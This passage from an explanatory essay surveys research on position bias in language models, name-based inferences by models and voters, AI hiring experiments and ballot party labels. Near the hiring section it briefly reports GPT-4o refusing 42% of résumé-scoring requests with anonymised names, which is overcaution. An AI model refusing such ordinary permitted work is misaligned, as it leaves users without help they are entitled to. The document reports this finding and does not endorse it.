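Research on models in 2023 and 2024 found that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question could change both a model's answers and its rank against other models. Many of those studies used models that developers have long since replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models. They ran each model four times on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, a general exam for language models, with the correct answer always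 at A in the first run, then at B, C and D. If position had no influence, accuracy would be the same in all four runs. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst runs. The last two columns are for prompts telling the model to think step by step, and the Chinese figures come from a translated sample of 1,425 questions.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
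|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The table only loosely supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less sensitive to position. The smallest model is the most sensitive in English, but Qwen3-235B has a bigger gap than Qwen3-8B when it answers directly, and GPT-5.2 has the biggest gap in Chinese. Reasoning seems to help more reliably than size. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used its longer "thinking" mode, the position of the right answer made almost no difference, though the researchers tried that mode only on DeepSeek models.

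The prompt can also create a preference for one letter. With five worked examples in front of each question, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread across the letters, and a small model can apparently pick up a default from them, much as Kang and colleagues' model learned to fall back on B and C.

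*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model correctly answered A when heat was listed there, but it also answered A when the options were reordered to put electrical energy, solar energy or light there. A test that used only the original order would have credited the model with knowing the answer.

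### One pair, two orders

With only two options, the simplest check is to ask the question twice and swap the options the second time. The swapped prompt is a matched control, a second version of the prompt that differs only in the cue being tested, which here is the order of the options.

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of items in both orders (all numbers here are invented). For 62 pairs, it chooses the same item both times. For 30, it chooses whichever item is listed first, and for 8, whichever is listed second. Each of the 62 consistent pairs adds one win to each position, because the chosen item is listed first once and second once. The first position therefore wins 62 + 2 × 30 = 122 of the 200 answers, or 61%. The model's choice changed with the order in 38% of the pairs, even though the 61% win rate looks like a modest bias.

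The first figure hides most of the second because the 30 and the 8 partly cancel out. If the split had been 19 and 19, the model would have chosen the option listed first exactly half the time and looked unbiased, even though its choice still changed in 38 pairs.

Ok and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If every option appears equally often in every slot, the unevenness of a model's answers equals the flip rate times the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order, and the skew is how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the slots. In the example, the flip rate is 0.38. The 38 changing pairs produce 76 answers, and 60 of them pick the first slot. The skew is therefore 60/76 − 0.5 = 0.289. The product, 0.38 × 0.289 = 0.11, is the 11 points by which 61% exceeds 50%.

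*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a real case close to the 19–19 split. In two studies, a model compared pairs in both orders and changed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. It leaned towards the second slot in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the second. Measuring only the lean would have missed the effect of order in the second study.

### Order or chance?

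The 38 changes in the invented example may not all be due to order. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that chose between the two options at random, with equal probability, would choose the same item twice in about 50 of the 100 pairs, the first slot twice in about 25 and the second slot twice in about 25. It would seem to depend on order in about half of the pairs, even though order had no effect on its answers.

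A 30-to-8 split is too lopsided to be pure chance, so order must have some influence in the example. But the two answers for each pair don't show which of the 38 changes were caused by order. To find out, researchers have to ask the same question several times in the same order and see how often the answer changes anyway. A model is giving a cue-based answer if it always picks the first slot, and guessing if its answer changes without any swap.

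In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 repeated requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of the changes that followed a swap. Ok and colleagues got a very different result when they asked three OpenAI models to answer 535 MMLU questions with a single letter:

| Model | Answer changed when the same order was repeated | Answer changed when the options were reordered |
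|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the request did. Luna changed its answer at least once across the four orders tested on 34% of the questions. Most of that was probably chance, but without the repeated requests it would have looked like a severe position effect.

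Li and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes answers more repeatable but hides how close the decision was. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a 2026 study of models that grade answers against a scoring guide, instead collects ten judgments per item under balanced orders, ten under random orders and ten under one fixed order, so that the three can be compared.

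### Which slot do models prefer?

Developers often use one model to judge which of two texts is better, and the many measurements of these choices disagree on which slot models favour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model judged pairs of summaries in both orders, and when it chose the same slot both times, that slot was the second in 91% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further that way, choosing the second slot both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned towards the second slot much more weakly. JEV leaned towards the second slot in one study, although its documentation describes a preference for the first. It is therefore unsafe to assume that models prefer the first option, and a preference measured in one model may not carry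 over to another task.

Stronger models still depend on order when the choice is hard. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw added. Models saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer about 66% of the time, but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order for about 46% of pairs (2 × (66 − 43)). Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were right in exactly one order for about one pair in six.

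These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. They also usually asked each version only once, so chance accounts for some of the changes. But chance doesn't explain all of them, because when a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first.

Ebadian and colleagues also checked whether models were just lucky when they chose correctly in only one order. Another model judged whether the explanation for each correct choice identified the added flaw. Opus 4.6's explanations did so 92% of the time. So in many of these pairs, the model could find the flaw in one order but still chose the flawed design in the other. An answer that changes with the order does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It may have the knowledge and fail to use it, as with the stored facts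 that models in Calderon and colleagues' study could not recall.

### Place or label?

In most multiple-choice questions, the first option is also called "A", so a model that keeps choosing it may be responding to its position or to its letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "A" is more common than "D" in English text, so a model may give it a higher probability whatever the question. That study moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. Because D was always last, the results don't show whether those models avoided the letter or the position. Li and colleagues' design has the same limitation.

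Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels independently of the order. For two options, X and Y, this takes four prompts:

| Listed first | Listed second | Choice if the model prefers the first place | Choice if it prefers the label "A" | Choice if it prefers X itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X | B: Y | X | X | X |
| B: X | A: Y | X | Y | X |
| A: Y | B: X | Y | Y | X |
| B: Y | A: X | Y | X | X |

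The usual swap compares only the first and third rows, where the preferences for place and for label lead to the same choices.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tested the effect of removing the option labels when models write multiple-choice questions and decide where to put the correct answer. With labels, Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Without labels, the models shifted towards the first place. In this task, then, the preference for the first place did not come from the letter "A", and the labels had been weakening it. This does not show whether models also prefer the first option when they answer questions that someone else has written.

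Ballots without letter or number labels avoid the problem, but Johnson and Miles found an effect a little like a label preference. Regardless of their place on the ballot, the three invented parties whose names came first alphabetically received 457 votes, and the other three received 263.

### Does uncertainty make order matter more?

Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the less accurate a model was on a benchmark, the more often its answers changed when the options were reordered (a rank correlation of −0.95). Part of this link is arithmetic, since a model that is always right can never change its answer. So they also measured, for each question, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two leading options in the original order. Given one question where the answer changed and one where it did not, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time.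 The link held, more weakly, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order. Whether an answer changes therefore depends on how close the leading options are in probability, not just on whether the model is right.

Pairwise judgments follow the same pattern. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two candidate answers are close in quality.

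The skew, however, was only weakly linked to accuracy. It reflected each model's general preference for certain letters. Ok and colleagues could estimate this preference from 5% of the questions and use it to predict where the changing answers would fall on the rest. Uncertainty seems to make a model's answer sensitive to order, and which option benefits seems to depend on the model's existing preferences.

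This suggests that order should matter a great deal on sparse-data questions, where no stored fact favors one option. But these benchmarks mostly test school knowledge and reasoning, and knowing a little about a topic may differ from knowing nothing about a name. Johnson and Miles's students are another reason for caution, because they did not simply show a stronger version of the preference found in real elections.

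### What averaging repairs

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and combine the answers. In the invented example, the 38 pairs whose winner changes with the order become ties, with one win for each item. Neither item can gain from its position, so a ranking based on these comparisons is fairer.

Averaging over the two orders does not show which item is better. It can also hide the model's inability to decide, because a tie caused by the order looks the same as a tie between two equally good items. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore lists the pairs whose verdict changes with the order separately and reports them alongside the ranking.

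Combining probabilities instead of answers can break some of the ties. Suppose a model gives item X a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, leaving 0.30 and 0.55 for item Y. The model picks whichever item comes first, but multiplying each item's two probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315 for X and 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 for Y, so X wins overall.

Ok and colleagues tested this method on questions with four or more options, multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. The effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy fell from 16.7 to 8.2 points. About a third of the answers that had changed with the order became stable, but many of these were wrong. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

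Reversing a list of four also fails to cancel some position preferences. An option at A moves to D and one at B moves to C, so a model that prefers the two outer letters to the two inner ones will still favour the same options after averaging over both orders. Using every rotation of the list avoids this but takes four requests instead of two.

Another method estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. This reduced how much results depended on the correct answer's position almost as much, to 9.6 points, but the flip rate hardly changed. The answers that still depended on order were just spread more evenly across the letters.

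Elections face a similar choice. Ohio rotated the order so that each candidate was listed first in some precincts, and the advantage largely evened out within a single election. California's draw is fair over many elections, but in any one contest a single candidate is listed first on every ballot and keeps the extra votes. Rotation spreads the votes that depend on position more evenly among the candidates, but it doesn't make voters better informed.

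Averaging also doesn't affect the 62 pairs in which the model chose the same item twice, even if some of those choices were based on another cue, such as a familiar-looking name.

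## What do voters and models infer from an unfamiliar name?

A name can suggest someone's sex, ethnicity or family origin to people who have never heard of them. Shuffling the order of the options doesn't remove this cue, so researchers who want to measure its effect have to change the names.

### Ballots with only names

In *Voting Can Be Hard, Information Helps*, Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine (2020) asked 962 people recruited online to vote in made-up elections for a city council, a county board and a parks board. Half saw only the candidates' names, and the other half also saw an occupation, such as lawyer or journalist. The researchers randomized the names, occupations and ballot positions. Surnames signalled whether a candidate was white, Asian or Latino, and first names whether a candidate was Black or a woman. In a separate check, about 1,000 people matched the names to the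 intended ethnic group roughly nine times out of ten.

The table shows the difference in a candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Names only | Names and occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates against white ones | −22 | −6 |
| Asian candidates against white ones | −10 | about 0 |
| Latino candidates against white ones | −10 | about 0 |
| Women against men | small advantage | very little effect |

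Respondents chose either one candidate out of two or three out of six, so the average candidate had a 50% chance of being chosen. Because the four ethnic groups were equally common, the names-only figures imply a chance of about 60% for white candidates, 50% for Asian and Latino candidates, and 39% for Black candidates.

The small overall advantage for women combines opposite preferences in the two parties. On names-only ballots, Democrats were about 13 points more likely to choose a woman than a man, while Republicans were about 6 points less likely to do so. Supporters of both parties penalised Black candidates, Republicans by 28 points and Democrats by 16.

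In a second experiment, 966 other people saw each candidate's occupation, age, university and political experience. Ethnicity then made no difference overall, and women had only a marginally significant advantage of 1.5 points. But Republicans still penalised Black and Latino candidates, and Democrats still favoured women by 6 points. This evidence is a little weaker than the result for occupations, because the fuller ballots went to a separate sample rather than a random part of the first.

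People with nothing at stake may choose differently from real voters. But in a blog post about the work, Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine describe a similar result in a real election, New York's 2016 Democratic primary, where voters chose little-known delegates to the party's convention. Party rules required half the candidates to be women. Voters favoured the women, but this advantage largely disappeared on ballots that clearly showed which presidential candidate each delegate supported. Ballot designs varied by county, so other differences between counties may explain part of the difference.

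### From a name to a political opinion

Voters who choose by name probably infer a group from the name, then use the group to infer something they care about, such as the candidate's views. Jones (2014), in *Revisiting Stereotypes of Non-White Politicians' Ideological and Partisan Orientations*, illustrates the second inference with research by the political scientist Monika McDermott (1997) and others. Someone who believes that women are more liberal than men may infer that an unfamiliar woman holds liberal positions. Crowder-Meyer and colleagues cite a later study by McDermott (1998), among others, as finding that voters overestimate how liberal female, Black and Latino candidates are. Their own respondents also rated invented candidates from these groups as more liberal than white or male ones.

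Each step loses information. If a name reveals nothing about a candidate's views beyond the candidate's group, then

P(view | name) = Σ P(group | name) × P(view | group)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The first term can be high. In US census records, for example, more than 90% of people named Rodriguez, Garcia or Hernandez identify as Hispanic. Suppose that 60% of candidates from one group favour rent control, compared with 45% of other candidates (both figures are invented). A name that belongs to the first group 90% of the time gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.585. A voter who sees the name and infers support for rent control will be right about the group nine times out of ten, but wrong about the policy four times out of ten.

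Inferences about ideology help explain why Republicans penalised Black candidates more than Democrats did, but not why Democrats penalised them at all, since Democrats should welcome a candidate who seems more liberal. Some voters may have been judging competence. Crowder-Meyer and colleagues asked 1,000 people how likely a candidate was to have served on a city council, and people gave higher estimates for men and for white candidates. Prejudice also mattered. Respondents who scored high on a measure of racial resentment were much less likely to choose Black candidates on names-only ballots.

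The inference about competence may be wrong even if it reflects who usually holds office. Crowder-Meyer and colleagues cite research showing that women and people of colour who run for office are better qualified than their male and white counterparts. A cue that is accurate for the general public or past councillors can therefore mislead voters about the candidates on the ballot.

Matson and Fine (2006), in *Gender, ethnicity, and ballot information*, studied real voters who knew little about the candidates besides their names. In November 1996, Miami-Dade County in Florida filled 57 seats on 15 new community boards. The contests had no incumbents or party labels, and the local media mostly ignored them. A candidate's gender was the strongest cue, but its effect depended on ethnicity, and Hispanic women were at the greatest disadvantage. Candidates who spent more did better, so voters may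 have known some of the names from the campaign. Ballot position had no significant effect, though 57 seats are too few to rule out a gain of one or two points like the one in California.

Names can influence voters even when the ballot shows party labels. In *Voter Response to Hispanic Sounding Names*, Barth, Mittag and Park examined nearly two decades of election results for lesser-known statewide offices in Texas. They found evidence that voters switched parties when their own party's candidate had a distinctively Hispanic name.

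### How well models read names

In 2020, Poerner and co-authors showed that language models used the look of people's names to answer questions about their birthplace or language. Current models are much better at inferring things from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, asked models to classify 10,000 Florida voters as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, with 2,500 from each group. Given only a full name, Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the voter's own description 82.8% of the time, against 25% for random guesses. Adding the voter's county raised this to 83.8%. A standard statistical method that combines census name tables with local demographics reached 78.0%. With only a surname, Gemini's accuracy fell to 69.7%, so first names added a good deal of information.

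The models could infer ethnicity without any stored facts about the person, so their answers were cue-based, with high cue validity. Some voter files are public, and a model might have memorised the people in them, but accuracy held up for voters who registered after the models' training ended, for states that never post their files publicly, and for invented names that appear in no voter file.

That validity depends on how distinctive a group's names are. In Lebanon, where Gemini had to choose among seven religious sects, it correctly classified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, because some sects' naming customs have converged. Where names overlap, models tend to choose the largest group too often. In one case, extra reasoning led GPT-5.4 mini to label 91% of an evenly balanced US sample as White, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%.

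A balanced sample also gives little idea of how often a label will be right in an ordinary town. Suppose a model correctly identifies 73% of Asian voters, as Gemini did in Florida when it was also given the county, and mislabels 2% of everyone else as Asian (an invented figure). In a town with 100 Asian voters and 9,900 others, it would correctly label 73 voters as Asian and mislabel 198 others, so only about 27% of the voters it labeled Asian would be Asian.

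Some errors cancel out in totals. When Dasanaike used Gemini to estimate India's religious composition from names on the voter rolls, the shares were off by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. But individuals whose names are untypical of their group can still be misclassified, and they may differ from the rest of the group in other ways. Hispanic voters with White-sounding names, for instance, tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods. A researcher who relies on names will tend to miss them and may underestimate how well off Hispanic voters are.

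### A name against a stated fact

A model can rely on a name's origin even when the prompt contains the answer. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) told Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small open model, that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. The model replied that neither of them did, because the name Li Wei is of Chinese origin.

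This is one output from one older model. It comes from a test with 156 such questions in each of 13 languages, and several small models did badly in many of those languages. The researchers deliberately avoided pairing names with their usual countries, so the test has no matched control in which Li Wei lives in China and Sergey in Russia. Without one, we can't tell from the error rates how many mistakes came from the names and how many from poor reading.

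A name can also narrow down an answer without settling it. Several of the models correctly answered that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when the researchers asked in Arabic, but not when they asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. His name suggests an Arabic-speaking country, but a model that cannot recall which one still has to pick from many.

### Equal candidates for a job

In hiring experiments, researchers give a model the same résumé under different names. These experiments are the closest match to a names-only ballot because only the name distinguishes the candidates. The method comes from research on employers. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) summarises the classic study, in which applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names.

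*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 American résumés that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had converted into the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the common surname Sato. The models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse.

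Female names received 0.16 points more on average, or about one extra point for every six comparisons. The next table gives each model's effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Model | Effect size in favour of female names |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 (not significant) |

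Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely. The average advantage fell only to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. They tried just one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

Replacing the names with a neutral placeholder removed nearly all of the difference. This made the male and female versions of each prompt identical, so no consistent difference could remain. The result therefore doesn't prove Hoffstedde and colleagues' conclusion that the name is the main source of the bias. The identical prompts still received different scores 17% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, which gives a useful measure of chance. This variation averages out over thousands of scores, but a single pair of scores cannot show that a name made a difference.

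Other experiments also found a preference for women. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured female candidates. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated candidates with female names as more qualified than those with male names and the same résumé, and were up to three times more likely to hire them. Yet they recommended lower pay for the women, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man.

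The order of the candidates can matter more than their names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four chose the stronger candidate significantly more often when that résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. If an experiment always listed the woman second, some of this position effect would therefore look like a preference for women.

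Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames, comparing those associated with officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes diverged widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 points each for the same complete résumé. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from both résumés, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78.

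These cases don't establish that names matter more when the evidence is weaker. The researchers picked them out afterwards from a large number of scores, and in another case the candidate with the disadvantaged group's surname scored 23 points higher. The gaps may be mostly noise, or they could be real effects of particular names that cancel out across each group. Scoring the same pairs repeatedly would show which.

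### Same group, different input

Swapping one name for another may change the number of tokens as well as the social group the name suggests. Nayeem and Rafiei found that tokenizers split many names into several tokens. For example, "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" is two. Of nearly 500,000 first names, only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers they examined.

Whether a name is a single token varies with the race and gender associated with it. Among more common names, 47% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of those associated with Black people. For male and female names, the figures were 50% and 26%. These gaps arise partly because common and short names are more likely to get their own token, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length.

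To see whether the difference matters inside a model, they matched 200 pairs of names on group, frequency, length and other features, so that the names in each pair differed mainly in their number of tokens. In prompts about fellowships, for example, they measured how strongly the model's intermediate layers favoured words such as "excellent" over words such as "lacking". The results differed systematically with the number of tokens. The number of tokens may not be the cause, because one name in a pair may also have appeared more often in the training text. Still, researchers who compare one typical White name with one typical Black name cannot tell how much of the difference comes from ethnicity. Using many names for each group, as Hoffstedde and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any single name but does not remove a difference shared across the group.

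### Does relevant information shrink the effect?

Adding an occupation to the ballot nearly eliminated the effect of names on voters. Models in the Japanese study were given a whole résumé and still favoured female names. The two experiments differ in an important way, so these results don't necessarily show that models respond less to relevant information than voters do.

Crowder-Meyer and colleagues assigned occupations at random, so voters often had to choose between candidates with different jobs, such as a lawyer and a journalist, which gave them something besides the name to base their choice on. In the hiring experiment, the two versions of the candidate had the same qualifications and differed only in name, so even a long résumé gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

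A name's effect on choices can also shrink while its weight stays the same. Suppose the chance of choosing a candidate over a rival is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x adds up the candidate's advantages. Against an equally qualified rival, a name that adds 0.45 to x gives the candidate a 61% chance, and one that subtracts 0.45 gives 39%, a gap of 22 points. If the candidate also has a better occupation that adds 2, the chances become 92% and 82%. The gap narrows to 10 points because the occupation makes the candidate likely to win with either name.

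This may explain some of the fall in the penalty for Black candidates from 22 to 6 points. It does not explain why the penalty for Asian and Latino candidates vanished, because this arithmetic can reduce a penalty but never remove it. So voters probably did rely less on names once they had other information.

For models, the closest test of added information is JobFair, an earlier hiring benchmark from which Hoffstedde and colleagues took their résumés. They report that seven of the ten models in JobFair were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias stayed largely the same when JobFair's researchers modified the résumés. This suggests that the amount of relevant information makes little difference, but as far as their summary shows, JobFair did not test models on names alone.

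A direct test would give a model the same pairs of names first alone, then with randomly assigned occupations, and then with full résumés of varying quality. Researchers would present each pair several times, in both orders, and count how often the model refused to choose. Refusals could be common with names alone, which give the model no proper basis for a decision.

Human behaviour sets no single standard for such a test. Employers in the classic callback study saw complete résumés, and names still had a large effect on whom they called back. That study is a better human comparison for hiring models than Crowder-Meyer and colleagues' ballots, which gave voters only a few words about each candidate.

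### Reasonable inference or unfair treatment?

One can defend a name-based answer as a reasonable inference from group averages or criticise it as unjustified treatment of an individual. The defence is partly testable, because a model that infers from averages should give answers that follow real differences between groups and change with the question.

Models that infer ethnicity from names broadly meet this standard, since they do well where names are distinctive and badly where ethnic groups share them. The hiring results meet it less well. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so an inference based on who usually holds such jobs would favour men for the role of finance manager. But the models favoured women for all four jobs and gave them higher scores for fitting into Japanese workplace culture. Hoffstedde and colleagues suspect that models learned a general preference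 in post-training that has little to do with Japan, though their experiment cannot establish the cause.

Lower pay recommendations for women may well reflect real pay gaps in the training text. A lower figure could then accurately predict what a woman will earn, but it can be unfair as advice on what to offer her, because it would repeat the gap for someone with the same qualifications as a man.

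Inferring from averages is easiest to defend when the question is about a group, such as the religious make-up of a region. For one person's birthplace, a name may be the best evidence available, but the answer should make clear that it relies on the name. "Probably Sweden, judging by the name" gives the reader a chance to correct a wrong guess, while "Sweden" alone looks like a remembered fact. The prompt about Li Wei had already stated where he lived, so an inference from his name could only make the answer worse.

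Voting is harder to classify. A voter has to predict how a stranger will act in office, and group averages may contain some information about that. Crowder-Meyer and colleagues argue that occupation is a fairer cue than ethnicity or gender, because people have some control over their occupation and judgments based on it are less shaped by past discrimination. But voters stereotype occupations too. In the second experiment, Republicans and conservatives avoided journalists, while Democrats and liberals preferred teachers. Access to professions such as law has also been unequal, so a preference for lawyers can perpetuate some of that inequality.

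To avoid the problem, an employer can delete names before a model sees the résumés, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, and other details, such as hobbies, can still hint at a candidate's background. Deletion is impossible for factual questions about a person, because the model needs the name to retrieve anything it has stored about them. If it has stored nothing, the name still gives it a cue to guess from.

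## When do party labels replace facts about a candidate?

A name gives voters only a weak hint about a candidate's politics, while a party label gives a much stronger one in just a word or a letter on the ballot. The label is still a surface cue, because it identifies the candidate's party but not what the candidate has said or done.

### What a label is worth

Kirkland and Coppock (2017), in *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels*, describe party as the strongest shortcut available to voters. A party label takes no effort to read and predicts a candidate's ideology and positions on issues fairly well. It is good evidence of how a city councillor will vote on taxes, but poor evidence of whether she can run a water department. American reformers used this argument in the early twentieth century to get party labels off local ballots. Roughly three quarters of elected city officials now run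 without them, according to Reece and Thompson (2026) in *Partisan Elections and Partisan Voting*.

Kirkland and Coppock tested whether people pay more attention to candidates' competence when they don't see party labels. Participants voted in five successive mayoral elections, each between two invented candidates. Each profile listed a randomly chosen race, gender, age, job and level of political experience, and some profiles also listed a party. They ran the experiment once with online workers and once with a nationally representative sample.

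Without party labels, the online workers preferred most candidates who had held office to complete novices by 25 to 30 percentage points, about 10 points more than when labels were shown. The effects of race and gender hardly changed, perhaps because participants, unlike voters who see only names, were always told the candidate's job and political career. Without labels, Democrats gave more weight to political experience, while Republicans in the national sample gave more weight to the candidate's job.

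Another possible explanation is that people give each fact more weight when a profile has five facts instead of six. Kirkland and Coppock checked this by comparing elections between candidates of the same party with elections between candidates of different parties. Every profile in this comparison had six facts, but party could not help anyone choose between two Democrats. The online workers again gave more weight to political experience when the candidates shared a party.

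The evidence from real elections is less clear. In 1,010 mayoral elections between 1945 and 2007, 30% of winners had no political experience when ballots showed parties, compared with 21% when ballots did not. But when one candidate had more experience than the other, that candidate won about as often with party labels (62%) as without them (61%).

### Voting for judges without labels

Cities that drop party labels may differ in other ways from cities that keep them, so Reece and Thompson looked at offices where the use of labels changed. North Carolina and Ohio both added labels to statewide judicial elections after years without them, while other statewide races on the same ballots had labels throughout.

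To measure party voting, they fitted a line to the results from each state's precincts:

Democratic share for judge = α + β × Democratic share at the top of the ballot

β measures how much a precinct's vote for judge changes with its vote at the top of the ballot, which is the race for president in North Carolina and for governor in Ohio. If β is 1, a precinct that is 10 points more Democratic than another at the top of the ballot is also 10 points more Democratic for judge. The average β was 0.42 without party labels and 0.95 with them. Labels also reduced the share of voters who left the judicial contest blank from 23% to 3%.

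Reece and Thompson used these figures to estimate how many people vote without knowing which judge belongs to their party. If those people choose at random, and informed voters support their own party 97.5% of the time, the share is

0.53 × 0.77 ÷ (2 × (0.975 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.43

where 0.53 is the increase in β when labels appear and 0.77 is the share who vote for a judge even without them. The estimates for everyone who votes at the top of the ballot are as follows:

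| Type of voter | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Knows enough to vote by party without a label | 34% |
| Votes without knowing the candidates' parties | 43% |
| Votes for a judge only if the ballot shows parties | 20% |
| Never votes for a judge | 3% |

The 43% estimate depends on these voters choosing at random. If other cues lead them to their own party's candidate 60% of the time, the estimate rises to 54%, because more of them are then needed to produce the same drop in party voting.

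Most of these voters could have found out the candidates' parties. The *Cleveland Plain Dealer* mentioned party in every endorsement Reece and Thompson checked, including those for judges whose party the ballot omitted. The Raleigh *News and Observer* did so in only 5 of its 15 endorsements in unlabelled judicial races. Yet labels had a similar effect in both states, which suggests that many people rely only on the ballot for this information.

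A 2004 contest for North Carolina's Court of Appeals suggests that voters may have used gender instead. Barbara Jackson, a Republican, ran against Alan Thornburg, a Democrat. Jackson did unusually well in Democratic areas and Thornburg in Republican ones. Reece and Thompson suggest that voters assumed the woman was the Democrat, a guess that is right more often than not.

But North Carolina then listed judicial candidates alphabetically, which put Jackson above Thornburg, and the presidential race on the same ballot listed the Democrat first. A Democrat who assumed that both races listed the Democrat first would also have chosen Jackson.

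### When the order of the parties misled voters

Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, using 13 statewide judicial contests in North Carolina between 2004 and 2016. Each contest had one Democrat and one Republican, listed without party labels. They call a contest flipped if it listed the two parties in the opposite order from the presidential race. Six of the 13 were flipped. Surnames and random draws determined the order of the judicial candidates, so whether a contest was flipped was close to a coin toss.

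Anyone who relied on the presidential order would have identified the parties correctly in 7 of the 13 contests, a cue validity of 0.54. The order was almost worthless, but voters had no easy way of knowing that.

North Carolina's 2016 Supreme Court race had no party labels on the ballot. The Democrat, Michael Morgan, was listed above the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds, while Donald Trump was listed above Hillary Clinton in the presidential race. Trump and Morgan each carried 76 of the state's 100 counties, including 52 that both won. Five Court of Appeals races on the same ballot did have party labels, and in each of them the Republican won at least 87% of Trump's counties. Across precincts, the correlation between Trump's vote share and the Republican judicial candidate's share was at least 0.97 in those five races, but only 0.69 in the Supreme Court race.

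One election could have had other causes, such as Morgan's personal appeal. Arlotto and colleagues therefore used results from all 13 contests, precinct by precinct, to estimate

Y = f(X) × T + g + ε

for each party separately. Y is the judicial candidate's share of the vote in a precinct, and X is the share won there by the same party's presidential candidate. T is 1 if the contest was flipped and 0 otherwise. The term g accounts for everything else, using more than 85,000 variables on voters, candidates and other races, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The function f(X) is the effect of a flip, which may vary with how partisan the precinct is.

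To find the share of partisans who voted for the wrong judge, the researchers calculated f(1), the effect in an imaginary precinct where everyone supports the same party for president. Any votes that its judge loses there because of a flip must come from the party's own supporters. For Democrats,

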